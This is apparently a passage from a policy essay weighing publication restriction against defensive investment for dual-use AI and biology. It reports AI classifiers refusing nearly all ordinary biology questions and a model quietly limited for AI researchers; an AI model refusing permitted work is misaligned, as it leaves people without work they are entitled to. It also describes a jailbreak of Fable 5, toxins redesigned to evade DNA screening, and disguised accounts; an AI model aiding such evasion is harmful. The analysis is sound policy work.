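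A more serious objection is that a private company decides who counts as a defender. It can favour its customers, exclude critics or competitors, and change the rules whenever it likes. Involving the US government in vetting reduces the company's discretion, but foreign defenders may then need that government's approval to protect their own power grids. The Chinese technology firms in Mosk's study could not obtain the model, although people outside China also use their software.

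Anthropic has partly answered this. Google, which sells competing models, was among the launch partners, and the October programme has published tiers with separate requirements. Anthropic has also suggested that an independent body, with members from business and government, might eventually take over such large security projects. That body could set the admission rules and hear appeals from applicants Anthropic had refused.

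The disclosure ledger provides a limited check in the meantime. Before Anthropic reveals the details of each flaw, it publishes a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from those details. Outsiders can later confirm that the company had the finding when it claimed to and did not alter it. Applications have no equivalent, so an outsider cannot tell whether Anthropic refused a hospital for poor security or for some worse reason.

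## What has happened in biology, where both responses have been used?

Biological defences usually take longer to build than software patches, cost more and reach people more slowly. The Covid-19 vaccines were an unusually favourable case, since researchers could build on years of work on related viruses. Even so, Britain authorised the first vaccine to complete large trials on 2 December 2020, almost 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January. Manufacturers then had to produce billions of doses, and health workers had to give them one at a time to people who could refuse. Mozilla, by contrast, could send its Firefox repairs to users automatically.

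Vaccines are also harder to test than software patches. A programmer can check a patch by attacking a copy of the program, but a vaccine needs trials on volunteers, and no ethical trial would expose them to a deadly virus that doctors cannot treat.

Attackers' work is also slow and expensive, because they need a laboratory, materials and hands-on experience. Much of the argument about AI and biological weapons is therefore about whether a chatbot can replace that experience.

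### How much does AI help a novice?

Until recently, most of the evidence came from written tests. Language models outperformed experts on questions about laboratory work, and in most public studies with human participants, people planned experiments or looked for information but did not carry out experiments. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a working laboratory.

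Over eight weeks in summer 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks that together imitated producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one used in gene therapy. The team randomly chose 77 participants to have access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Staff assessed the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

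Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, against five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). In the AI group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3 per cent in the internet group, though chance could plausibly explain the gap. The AI group also succeeded at that task about six days sooner, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps that the team monitored. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, the team estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

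Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, AI users became less confident that the models were helping them, while people without AI became more confident that it would have helped. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices could not recognise a wrong answer or tell what to ask next, and that watching someone do a procedure teaches more than reading about it.

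The trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. The team had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The study was also easier than a real attempt in some ways. Participants received an equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, which an attacker would have to acquire, and they did not have to join the separate tasks into one project. But the study may also have understated how much AI could help. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and two fifths of the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work. The models are also more than a year old, and later ones may give better advice. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the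 worst that leading models could do.

The participants were also less skilled than the attackers of moderate ability who, according to Shevlane and Dafoe, benefit most from publication. A biology graduate can recognize and discard a model's bad suggestions, so a weak result for beginners is little evidence of what a graduate could do. Restrictions designed only to stop amateurs could miss this more important group.

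### Leaving viruses out of the training data

Besides chatbots, biologists use AI models that have a similar architecture but learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of text. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, is a DNA model with open weights. Its developers chose not to train it on the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes people, other animals and plants.

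The exclusion had a measurable effect on Evo 2, which performed poorly at predicting how mutations affect viruses that infect humans (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*). The developers of ESM3, a protein model, also removed viral data and found that the model's scores on virus-related tests fell noticeably.

Other researchers, including some of Bloomfield's co-authors, then trained Evo 2 further on human-infecting viruses. It became better than the released version at predicting viral sequences it had not seen, and at one prediction task concerning the virus that causes Covid-19. Someone with the weights and the missing data can therefore undo at least part of the safeguard. Because the comparison was with the released version, it does not show whether the extra training recovered everything that the exclusion had removed.

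The Singapore research agenda described filtering training data as the hardest safeguard to remove from an open-weight model. That may still be right, but it is much less reassuring when anyone can download the excluded data for free. An attacker then needs some computing time and expertise to get around the filtering. The filtering hinders other users more, because a vaccine researcher who downloads Evo 2 also gets the weaker model. According to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), the main option for keeping a dangerous ability out of a model is to exclude large amounts of data, whereas the most competitive models use everything available.

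Developers have also had to guess which data to exclude. Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told Axios that developers have no expert-backed guidance on which data pose a meaningful risk (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026).

### The Biosecurity Data Levels

Pannu and colleagues proposed such guidance in *Science* in February 2026. They want to control the most dangerous data before developers can train on them, so that it would matter less whether each developer chooses to exclude them. More than 100 researchers had already endorsed data controls at a conference marking the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar meeting, where geneticists agreed on safety rules for recombinant DNA.

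The proposal sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what a model could learn from them. The table summarises the version in Bloomfield and colleagues' companion paper. Each level includes the safeguards of the levels below it.

| Level | What the data could teach a model | Who gets access | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | Anyone | None required |
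| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Registered users | Access logs, download limits and alerts for unusual activity |
| BDL-2 | Traits of animal viruses, such as the ability to infect new species | Users with verified identities | Hardware security keys and watermarks for tracing leaks |
| BDL-3 | Traits of human viruses, such as how easily they spread | Users with approval for a particular purpose | A secure computing environment |
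| BDL-4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than natural ones | Users who pass screening in advance | A stricter version of that environment |

In a secure computing environment known as a trusted research environment, researchers bring their code to the data and take away only results that someone has checked. Health researchers in England already study patient records this way. For the most hazardous data, the environment would also stop users from exporting the weights of any model they trained there. Some of the other tools are less mature. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that a watermark may not survive editing, and that hiding data from the people analysing them may prove impossible.

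An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules in the United States. Scientists would classify their data before collecting them, and a committee would review the classification by a guaranteed deadline. The rules would bind companies as well as holders of government grants, unlike most earlier American rules on risky biological research.

The controls would apply only to newly created data because, according to Axios, nobody can recall high-risk data once they are on the open web. Scientists would also keep access to the existing databases they use every day. But so would anyone who wanted to retrain a model like Evo 2 on public sequences, so the proposal will protect people only if future data are considerably more useful to an attacker than existing data.

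Bloomfield and colleagues argue plausibly that experiments linking genetic differences to traits will be especially informative, because it is hard to predict from a genome alone how a virus will behave in a body. Those experiments are expensive and require expertise, whereas computing power and programming help are widely available. Few groups can therefore produce the data, which gives data control one of the advantages that Sandberg found in successful restrictions. Control over data might also let developers release models more freely, because a downloaded model would be harder to retrain for harm.

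A similar proposal covers the models themselves. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), an essay by a University of Virginia academic, describes a January 2026 report by Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit. The report divides biological AI tools into four levels of risk. Tools at the lowest level would require no checks on users, while those at the highest would require documents about each project and oversight by the user's institution. Carter and Butchello note that hosting a model can widen access as well as reduce risk, presumably because a small laboratory can use it without buying its own chips.

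### Objections to limiting data

Critics can object that the levels rest on a guess about what models need. Some models already use sequences alone, without experimental data on traits, to predict how well viruses will replicate. If larger models learn to do this well from public sequences, controls on new experiments would burden scientists and provide very little protection. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that the levels would then need revision. They call for tests that add or remove particular datasets and measure the effect. Pannu told Axios that people keep failing to predict what AI will be able to do, so they should try to prevent the worst outcomes without waiting for certainty. That is a reason to act early, but it does not show that data are the right thing to control. The tests would also cost little compared with a permanent bureaucracy.

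Controls could also slow the response to an epidemic, a concern that *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, but the timing would matter. The World Health Organization declared Covid-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020, 19 days after scientists published the genome. If restrictions had ended only then, vaccine developers outside the approved group could have lost almost three weeks. An unannotated genome would probably fall under BDL-1, where registration might take minutes, but early experiments on how the virus spread would face stricter controls. A better rule would lift restrictions when laboratories first report an unexplained cluster of cases.

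Data rules in biology have also restricted more research than intended. Andrew Lynn, a neuroscientist at the University of Louisville, wanted brain scans and questionnaires from a large American study of child development. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *New NIH security rules for genomic data sets are slowing research* (2026), the study's website warned that he would soon need specially secured servers because the study also held genomic data, which he did not plan to use. These rules exist to protect volunteers' privacy, not to guard the public against pathogens, but rules for a pathogen database could easily have the same problem.

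Bloomfield and colleagues report that committees at the National Institutes of Health can take months to decide who may see genetic data, and that scientists find some refusals arbitrary and almost impossible to appeal. They propose narrow technical definitions, guaranteed fast decisions, appeals to a neutral body, and a shared secure platform, funded by Congress, that small laboratories could use. These proposals are sensible, but they all depend on how well a new agency works. If Congress created the agency but underfunded the platform, scientists would face the restrictions without the support meant to offset them.

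Scientists who restrict access to their work can also lose career credit for it. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance*, whose author sits on promotion committees, says that these committees took years to start rewarding open-source software and that most would not value a controlled release in the same way. A university group would also have to pay to host its model for years. These objections concern models, but a scientist who has to restrict access to a dataset faces a similar loss of credit. Funders could help by counting controlled releases as research output and paying for the hosting.

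The controls would ultimately need international cooperation, because a database restricted in one country can be published openly in another. Bloomfield and colleagues expect governments to see a common interest in cooperating. They cite the Human Genome Project as a precedent, but that project got countries to share data, and getting them all to withhold it is considerably harder.

### The warning about AI-designed proteins

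The clearest case in biology of combining restriction with investment began with a private warning. Scientists usually order genes from companies that make DNA, and the larger companies screen orders for toxins and dangerous pathogens. In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann asked whether AI could redesign a toxic protein so that screening software no longer recognised it. They worked entirely on computers and made none of the proteins.

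Nearly all of their first designs got through. Horvitz took the results to a workshop in October 2023. Greg McKelvey, then responsible for biosecurity at the White House's National Security Council, held up the paper there and told him, "You probably don't want to distribute this." The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025) reports the exchange.

Horvitz's group then followed a practice from computer security. It told screening-software makers, DNA companies and government officials what it had found, and worked with them confidentially for ten months. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* describes how the group decided whom to tell. Jake Beal of RTX BBN Technologies, whose screening software had failed the test, reasoned that secrecy offered no protection against people who already had the tools and skill to repeat the work within hours.

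The group eventually tested roughly 76,000 altered versions of 72 harmful proteins. *'Up to 100%' of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* (Ticong, 2025) reports that one screening tool had flagged only about 23 per cent of the variants. After most software makers upgraded their products, the tools flagged 72 per cent on average and nearly all the designs that looked most hazardous. *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* (Science News) puts the share still missed at about 3 per cent, which presumably refers to that hazardous group. The 23 and 72 per cent figures are not strictly comparable, because the first is for one tool and the second is an average across several.

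Nobody knows how many of the designs would have been toxic. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that a laboratory test would be an important check on the threat, but that treaties against biological weapons might forbid it (*AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, Michigan Public, 2025). Defenders therefore have to rely on computer estimates of which variants matter, which a software company testing a patch rarely has to do.

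The repair took months rather than years because DNA screening is software, so its developers could update their programs and send the new versions to DNA companies. This makes screening an attractive biological defence, but also an exceptional one, since a software update could not have fixed a weakness in a vaccine.

Horvitz's group disclosed the problem only after DNA companies had widely adopted the repairs, and the paper appeared in *Science* in October 2025, about two years after the workshop. Software companies rarely get that long to fix a flaw, partly because attackers are constantly looking for the same flaws. According to Beal, the protein problem was also easy to rediscover, so waiting that long was safe only if very few people with bad intentions were looking for it.

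Some evidence suggests that few people were trying to misuse synthetic DNA. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a large DNA manufacturer, told NPR that his company had referred fewer than five orders to law enforcement in ten years. He thought the number of people attempting misuse might be close to zero. Referrals don't include orders that the screening software missed or attackers who bought elsewhere, but they suggest that attacks are far less frequent in biology than in computer security.

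### Publishing a sensitive paper in tiers

The group still had to decide how much to publish. Some of the officials and experts it consulted wanted full transparency so that people could build on the work, while others urged restraint. *Science* rejected the first version because it was too vague for anyone to reproduce the work. Horvitz told *The Tech* that he was not surprised, since preventing attackers from reproducing it was part of the aim.

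The solution was to publish the paper and put the sensitive data and code under the control of the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* (2025) describes the arrangement. Applicants give their identity, employer and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. The material is tiered by how dangerous it is, and approved users sign agreements that include confidentiality terms. IBBIS can declassify material when the risk falls, and another organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the system permanently.

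IBBIS now has the kind of vetting system that was missing during the dispute over the H5N1 papers. Microsoft believes a leading journal had never before formally endorsed tiered access to manage such a hazard. The endowment is as important as the committee because someone has to answer requests, check applicants and keep the files secure for decades, and a three-year research grant cannot pay for that.

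This approach may be difficult to repeat, because Horvitz had a wealthy employer, direct access to chief executives and officials, and two years to spend on the problem. A doctoral student who found a similar weakness would need someone else to provide all of these. A standing disclosure fund open to anyone would probably be a better investment than a separate endowment for each dangerous paper.

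### Who has to screen DNA orders?

DNA companies use software to compare each ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins, and their staff check whether the buyer and the stated purpose are plausible. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* concludes that this screening has made it less likely that anyone can buy known pathogenic sequences from participating companies without scrutiny.

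The tools give similar results on familiar threats. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology sent their developers a blind test based on current recommendations. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset for assessing baseline nucleic acid sequence screening* reports that every tool detected more than 95 per cent of the dangerous sequences and classified more than 97 per cent of all sequences correctly. The AI-designed proteins were much harder to detect because they did not closely resemble anything in the databases. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* argues that lists of known pathogens will never cover everything someone could build, and that screeners will need AI tools of their own.

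Public money has paid for part of this defence. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, began funding better screening software in 2017, and BBN was among the recipients. But DNA companies bear most of the running costs and receive few of the benefits. If a company receives 100,000 orders a year and its software wrongly flags 1 per cent, its staff must review 1,000 harmless orders. At Twist's rate, they would refer fewer than one order to the police every two years. A competitor that does not screen avoids this work and can deliver sooner.

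Most large companies screen voluntarily through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group that has for years said its members hold about 80 per cent of world capacity. Ticong notes that some suppliers still do not screen. An attacker needs only one of them, so getting them to screen may achieve more than raising detection from 95 to 99 per cent at the companies that already do.

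That is a strong argument for a legal requirement, but governments have mostly relied on guidance. Britain's 2024 guidance is voluntary. That year, the White House told researchers with federal grants to buy only from suppliers that screen. An executive order of May 2025 gave officials 90 days to revise or replace that policy, and they missed the deadline. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would impose a legal duty to screen. Grant conditions are easier to introduce than a law, but they do not bind private buyers, and attackers are unlikely to have federal grants.

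Neither universal screening nor the Biosecurity Data Levels would do much to stop states, the most capable attackers, because they can make their own DNA and collect their own data. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, warned after the protein study that attention to software flaws could distract people from secret state weapons programmes.

### Detecting a pathogen early

Early detection can help regardless of who made a pathogen, and even if it arose naturally. Since 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has run a national programme that tests wastewater for signs of infection. Most such tests look for particular viruses. Metagenomic sequencing instead reads the genetic material of everything in a sample, so it can in principle reveal a pathogen that nobody was looking for. It costs more because most of the material comes from harmless microbes.

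AI may make those readings easier to interpret. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) used the Arc Institute's Evo 2 model to search metagenomic data for features relevant to biosecurity. Because of the risk of misuse, the team offers its code and data only to suitable researchers, after a review. As with Grover, attackers could learn from a public detector.

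An earlier warning can do more to contain an outbreak than to speed up a vaccine. If infections double every week, health officials who act four weeks sooner face one sixteenth as many cases, which may be few enough to trace and isolate. Starting four weeks sooner on a vaccine that takes 11 months shortens the wait by less than a tenth. The benefit of an early warning depends on hospitals and health departments being ready to act on an ambiguous signal, so a funder who pays only for sequencing machines may fund warnings that nobody acts on.

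## Under what conditions does each response work better?

Restricting publication fails if someone else releases the result or if defenders also needed it, while investing in defences fails if the defence comes late, helps attackers or never reaches the people at risk. The better choice depends on how fast a community must act, how long the protection has to last, how many others must cooperate, how easily people can undo a mistake, what honest researchers lose, and who the attackers are.

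### Speed and duration

A restriction can take effect within hours if the dangerous capability runs on a company's own servers. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. It also gave a few vetted cyber defenders Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government applied export controls to both models that Friday, which required Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Willison (2026), who was sending Fable 5 a test message about once a minute that evening, received a normal reply just before 6.58 p.m. Pacific time and an error message a minute later.

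Research funding cannot work that quickly. DARPA's contest took two years to produce tools that repair software, and maintainers then had to adopt them. Simple procedures, such as the call-back rule for payments, are the main exception.

Restriction no longer works quickly once people can download the result, as happened with VibeVoice. A research community using restriction must recognise the danger before release, whereas a funder can start paying for defences after the first crimes and still prevent later ones.

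Investment usually protects for longer than restriction. A restriction lasts until another group reproduces the result or someone leaks it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. The UK AI Security Institute's 2026 estimate for cyber tasks was 4 to 7 months. The two estimates cover different tasks, so they don't prove that the gap has narrowed, but both suggest that a restriction would last for months or a couple of years. A software patch permanently removes a flaw from every machine that installs it, though other defences, such as voice-clone detectors, need regular updates.

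### Undoing a mistake

A laboratory can reverse a decision to withhold a result but not a decision to publish it, which favours restriction when the evidence is poor and likely to improve soon.

The Fable 5 suspension is a good test of this argument because the evidence did improve. The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got past the model's safeguards and prompted it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then found that weaker models, including one of OpenAI's and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day, 19 days after suspending it.

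If Anthropic is right, the suspension kept almost nothing from attackers. The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion, although it says government testers also considered its safeguards extraordinarily strong. Reviewing the evidence took about two weeks, and a short pause during a review can be sensible even if the danger turns out to be minor. The breadth of the order is harder to defend, because it also took Mythos 5 away from the defenders Anthropic had reserved it for. Some American organisations got it back after 26 June, while foreign partners waited longer.

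Lifting a restriction also does not always restore what it prevented. The firms in Gross's study were still patenting less in the affected fields more than a decade after wartime secrecy ended. Spillover from investment is similarly hard to reverse, because a funder can cancel a grant but cannot undo what attackers have already learned from a published paper. Defensive research with high spillover therefore needs the same review before publication as any other dangerous research.

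### The cost to legitimate research

Honest researchers are easier to deter than criminals. Sandberg explains that they usually work openly, in organisations that try to obey the law and depend on funding and prestige. Bans on recreational drugs drastically reduced scientific research on them, and research on psychedelics is only now recovering. Meanwhile, illegal producers developed a new way to make fentanyl and designed drugs that the bans did not cover.

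AI companies can reduce this drawback by restricting only some uses of a model, but the restrictions may still hinder defenders. Fable 5 uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block risky requests. To end the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier that stops the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

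Biologists lost much more, because Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions diverted to a weaker model, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). *Five Things* (2026), a biodefence newsletter, reports that Fable 5 would not even help interpret laboratory measurements. An update in August reduced these diversions by about 85 per cent, but the classifier continued to block virology, toxicology and the design of molecules, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology and drug development.

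Anthropic argues that the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. That is a good reason to prefer a partial restriction to a complete one, but it does not help a vaccine researcher. The company also explains why a classifier cannot easily make an exception for medicine. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A pharmacologist or a poisoner could ask for help with similar work. Anthropic has since introduced a programme to verify life scientists, because it is often impossible to tell from a question alone whether the request is legitimate.

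Investment rarely stops anyone from working, and it displaces little other research when the money is new. Sandberg notes that researchers welcome new funding but strongly resist cuts, and he expects differential investment to fail when one group can gain only at another's expense.

### States and small groups

Restriction works best against people who could use a result but could not produce it, a group that includes many fraudsters but few states. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported that American laboratories could face a government speed limit that their Chinese rivals would not, and that two evaluations found Chinese systems had already caught up with the best American ones in cybersecurity. The UK institute estimates that closed models still lead open-weight ones by several months. If either assessment is right, withholding an American model would not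 hold back a state with its own AI industry for long.

Biology may be an exception for now, because withholding a capability can hinder even a state if only one company's model has it. Anthropic's tests suggest that Fable 5 could give a malicious user biological capabilities unavailable elsewhere. The company cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

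Some evidence suggests that skilled scientists want this access enough to evade restrictions. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, the company closed the accounts of researchers who had disguised their location and the purpose of their work. Some requests came through a platform whose users included virologists with ties to civilian and military institutions. Anthropic could notice the pattern and close the accounts only because it hosted the model and the researchers had not downloaded the weights.

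Defences can work against both states and small groups, but some work much better against small groups. A patch stops both a fraud ring and an intelligence agency from exploiting a flaw, and an air filter removes a virus whoever made it. Detectors and DNA screening mainly stop people who, unlike states, lack the means to get around them.

### The unilateralist's curse

A restriction requires every group that has the result to withhold it, which is difficult even if all of them are honest and want the best for the public. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

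Suppose publication would be harmful, and each of $N$ groups has an independent probability $p$ of wrongly judging it beneficial. The chance that at least one group publishes is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^N.$$

If 20 groups each have an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to publish a result, the chance that at least one publishes it is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64 per cent. The most optimistic group decides for everyone, which Bostrom and his co-authors call the unilateralist's curse.

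They derive $p$ from the size of the harm. Each group's estimate is the true value of publishing plus a random error that follows a bell curve centred on zero. If the true value is one standard deviation of the error below zero, a single group wrongly publishes about 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one group publishes is about 50 per cent with four groups and 58 per cent with five. Groups rarely make this mistake when the harm is larger, so the curse matters most for results that are moderately harmful on balance.

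The 64 per cent figure depends on the groups making independent errors. If they all made the same mistakes, the chance would be 5 per cent. Laboratories in one field share training and evidence, so the real figure is probably between the two.

Good intentions alone cannot solve the problem, so Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which groups become more reluctant to act alone. Groups could share their reasoning before acting, although this may reveal the dangerous information. They could also each demand stronger evidence. In one worked example, each of two groups should act only if the benefit appears to exceed 0.54 standard deviations, and each of four groups only if it appears to exceed 1. Finally, they could defer to a vote or an institution. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they stopped recombinant DNA research until the Asilomar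 conference could agree on rules the following February.

The curse also applies in reverse when any one group can block a good action. For example, all four wartime patent reviewers had to agree before the Patent Office could lift a secrecy order. If each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly objecting to a harmless invention, at least one will object 34 per cent of the time. A majority vote avoids both problems because neither the most optimistic nor the most cautious member decides alone.

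History gives some reason to doubt the principle. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues themselves do not claim that past conformity would have made the world better. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret account of the Vietnam War. Most others with access would presumably have voted against leaking them. In reply, they suggest that people may remember lone dissenters' successes better than their failures. They add that scholars in earlier centuries were probably too deferential, whereas modern science rewards people for acting first.

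Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, offers a more useful way to decide when the curse matters. In his example, a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should send it for further testing, even if more cautious colleagues would not, because later trials exist to catch dangerous drugs. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, where society has no later check. Posting a dangerous method online fits this description, since nobody can stop readers from using it afterwards.

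### One willing funder is enough

The same arithmetic supports Sandberg's point that a good defensive project needs only one willing funder. If each of five funders independently has a 30 per cent chance of supporting it, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.7^5$, or about 83 per cent.

But one mistaken funder can also start a harmful project. If each of the five has a 10 per cent chance of misjudging a project that would help attackers more than defenders, the chance that at least one supports it is 41 per cent. Having many funders therefore helps only if they recognise good projects more often than they misjudge bad ones. Funders do have more time than publishers to catch a mistake. A file is public within minutes, but a research project may take years, so other people can object before it produces anything dangerous. Funders could use that time to get outside review of projects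 with high potential spillover, and let a single funder approve the rest.

Differential investment needs only one funder to start the work, but many institutions may have to adopt the finished defence. If protection requires five institutions to adopt it and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of doing so, all five will adopt it only 59 per cent of the time. DNA screening comes close to this case, because an attacker needs only one supplier that does not screen. Most defences depend less on universal adoption. For example, a bank that detects cloned voices protects its own customers even if other banks do not.

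| | Publication restriction | Differential investment |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Hours for a hosted model; too late once the result is public | Usually years; days for a simple procedure |
| Duration | Until a rival catches up or someone leaks it | Until attackers adapt; permanent for some repairs |
| Cooperation | Every group that has the result | One funder to start, but often many users to install |
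| Reversibility | Easy to lift, though lost research may not return | Funders can stop paying but cannot recall published spillover |
| Cost to legitimate research | High if defenders need what attackers want | Mainly the other work the money could have supported |
| Effect on states | Small, unless the capability exists nowhere else | Large for repairs, smaller for detectors |
| Effect on small groups | Large while they cannot build or obtain the result | Large where the defence reaches their targets |

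These differences favour restriction when few groups have a result, others cannot soon reproduce it, and it would do serious harm before any defence was ready. They favour investment when many groups could produce the result and a workable defence needs only money or users. A new method of altering a virus may meet the conditions for restriction, while voice cloning now clearly meets those for investment.

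### Using both

Communities can also combine the two, and the earlier exposure model, in which investment leaves $G - (1-\sigma)x$ months of exposure, shows how much this might help. Suppose a restriction also delays attackers by $w$ months and defenders by $kw$, because defenders also lose access to the result. The exposure period becomes

$$E = G - (1-\sigma)x - (1-k)w.$$

The table extends the earlier hypothetical fraud example. It uses $G = 12$, $x = 6$, $\sigma = 0.25$, $w = 5$ and $k = 0.6$, so the restriction delays defenders by three months.

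| Policy | Attackers gain the capability | Protection is ready | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | January 2028 | January 2029 | 12 months |
| Restriction alone | June 2028 | April 2029 | 10 months |
| Investment alone | Mid-November 2027 | July 2028 | 7.5 months |
| Both | Mid-April 2028 | October 2028 | 5.5 months |
| Both, with full access for defenders ($k = 0$) | Mid-April 2028 | July 2028 | 2.5 months |

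Giving defenders full access shortens exposure by three months, as much as another four months of progress on the defence would. Vetting defenders quickly may therefore be a better use of money than more research. Anthropic tried something similar to the last row with Project Glasswing.

If $k$ is above 1, restriction delays defenders more than attackers and lengthens the exposure period. The Fable 5 suspension may have had this effect. If attackers could get the same help from Haiku 4.5, the suspension hardly delayed them, while the defenders using Mythos 5 lost at least two weeks.

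The unilateralist's curse also reduces the benefit of restricting publication. If there is a 64 per cent chance that another group publishes immediately, the expected delay to attackers falls from five months to 1.8, and the expected exposure period with full access for defenders rises from 2.5 months to about 5.7.

The effects of the two policies add up only if neither policy changes how well the other works. Restriction can make investment more effective by keeping the details of defensive research from attackers. If it reduced $\sigma$ from 0.25 to 0.1, the exposure period under both policies would fall from 5.5 months to 4.6. But restriction can also waste research money. If the funded researchers could not study the withheld model properly and brought protection forward by only three months instead of six, the two policies together would leave 7.75 months of exposure, slightly more than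 investment alone. The benefits also stop adding up once protection arrives before the attack, because further delay only burdens legitimate users.

### Who may decide what to withhold?

A restriction binds people who disagree with it, so someone needs the authority to impose it. In the Fable 5 dispute, a company and a government each claimed that authority, and users objected to both.

Anthropic had limited what Fable 5 would do for AI researchers, and some of them said it had done so secretly. Fortune (2026) quoted Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, calling it "appalling" to lose access "in an under the table fashion". *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* (Dent, 2026) reported on 11 June, two days after the launch, that the company had made the limits visible but kept them. This was an improvement because researchers who know about a limit can use another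 model, whereas they might otherwise trust a bad answer. It did not settle whether Anthropic should be the one to set the limits.

The government overruled Anthropic the next day. *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (Axios, 2026) reported that dozens of prominent security leaders feared the decision would weaken American defences. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said it had set a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research". His claim now looks too strong, since access returned within three weeks. But a company considering building a defensive tool now has to allow for losing it overnight.

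Companies and governments have different weaknesses as judges. A company knows its model and can see how people use it, but it is unelected and profits from some decisions. It may also have to act on suspicion. One of the blocked researchers wanted help with a grant proposal to modify the chikungunya virus, and Tom's Guide notes that Anthropic could not tell whether the researchers meant harm. Closing the accounts was reasonable given the disguises, but a scientist with a legitimate project would need somewhere to appeal. A government has a public mandate and secret intelligence about threats, but it can act for political reasons. In June, the government also had no agreed standard for judging how serious a jailbreak was.

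Scientists could instead decide together, but they would have to agree on who gets a vote. Bostrom and colleagues consider a vote among everyone able to carry out the action, but note that it leaves out people who would suffer the consequences and people who could have developed the capability but chose not to because they thought it harmful. A vote among leading AI laboratories would likewise exclude banks and hospitals, as well as any company that chose not to compete for safety reasons, so it would probably lean towards release. Bostrom and colleagues also ask whether a participant who intends to ignore an unwelcome result should be allowed to vote.

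Better rules would help whoever decides. Anthropic is drafting a scale for rating jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would measure how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how little effort it takes, and how easily someone else could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would have scored low on the first of these, so a shared scale might have prevented the suspension. But companies gain from low scores, so a government institute or another independent body should do the scoring.

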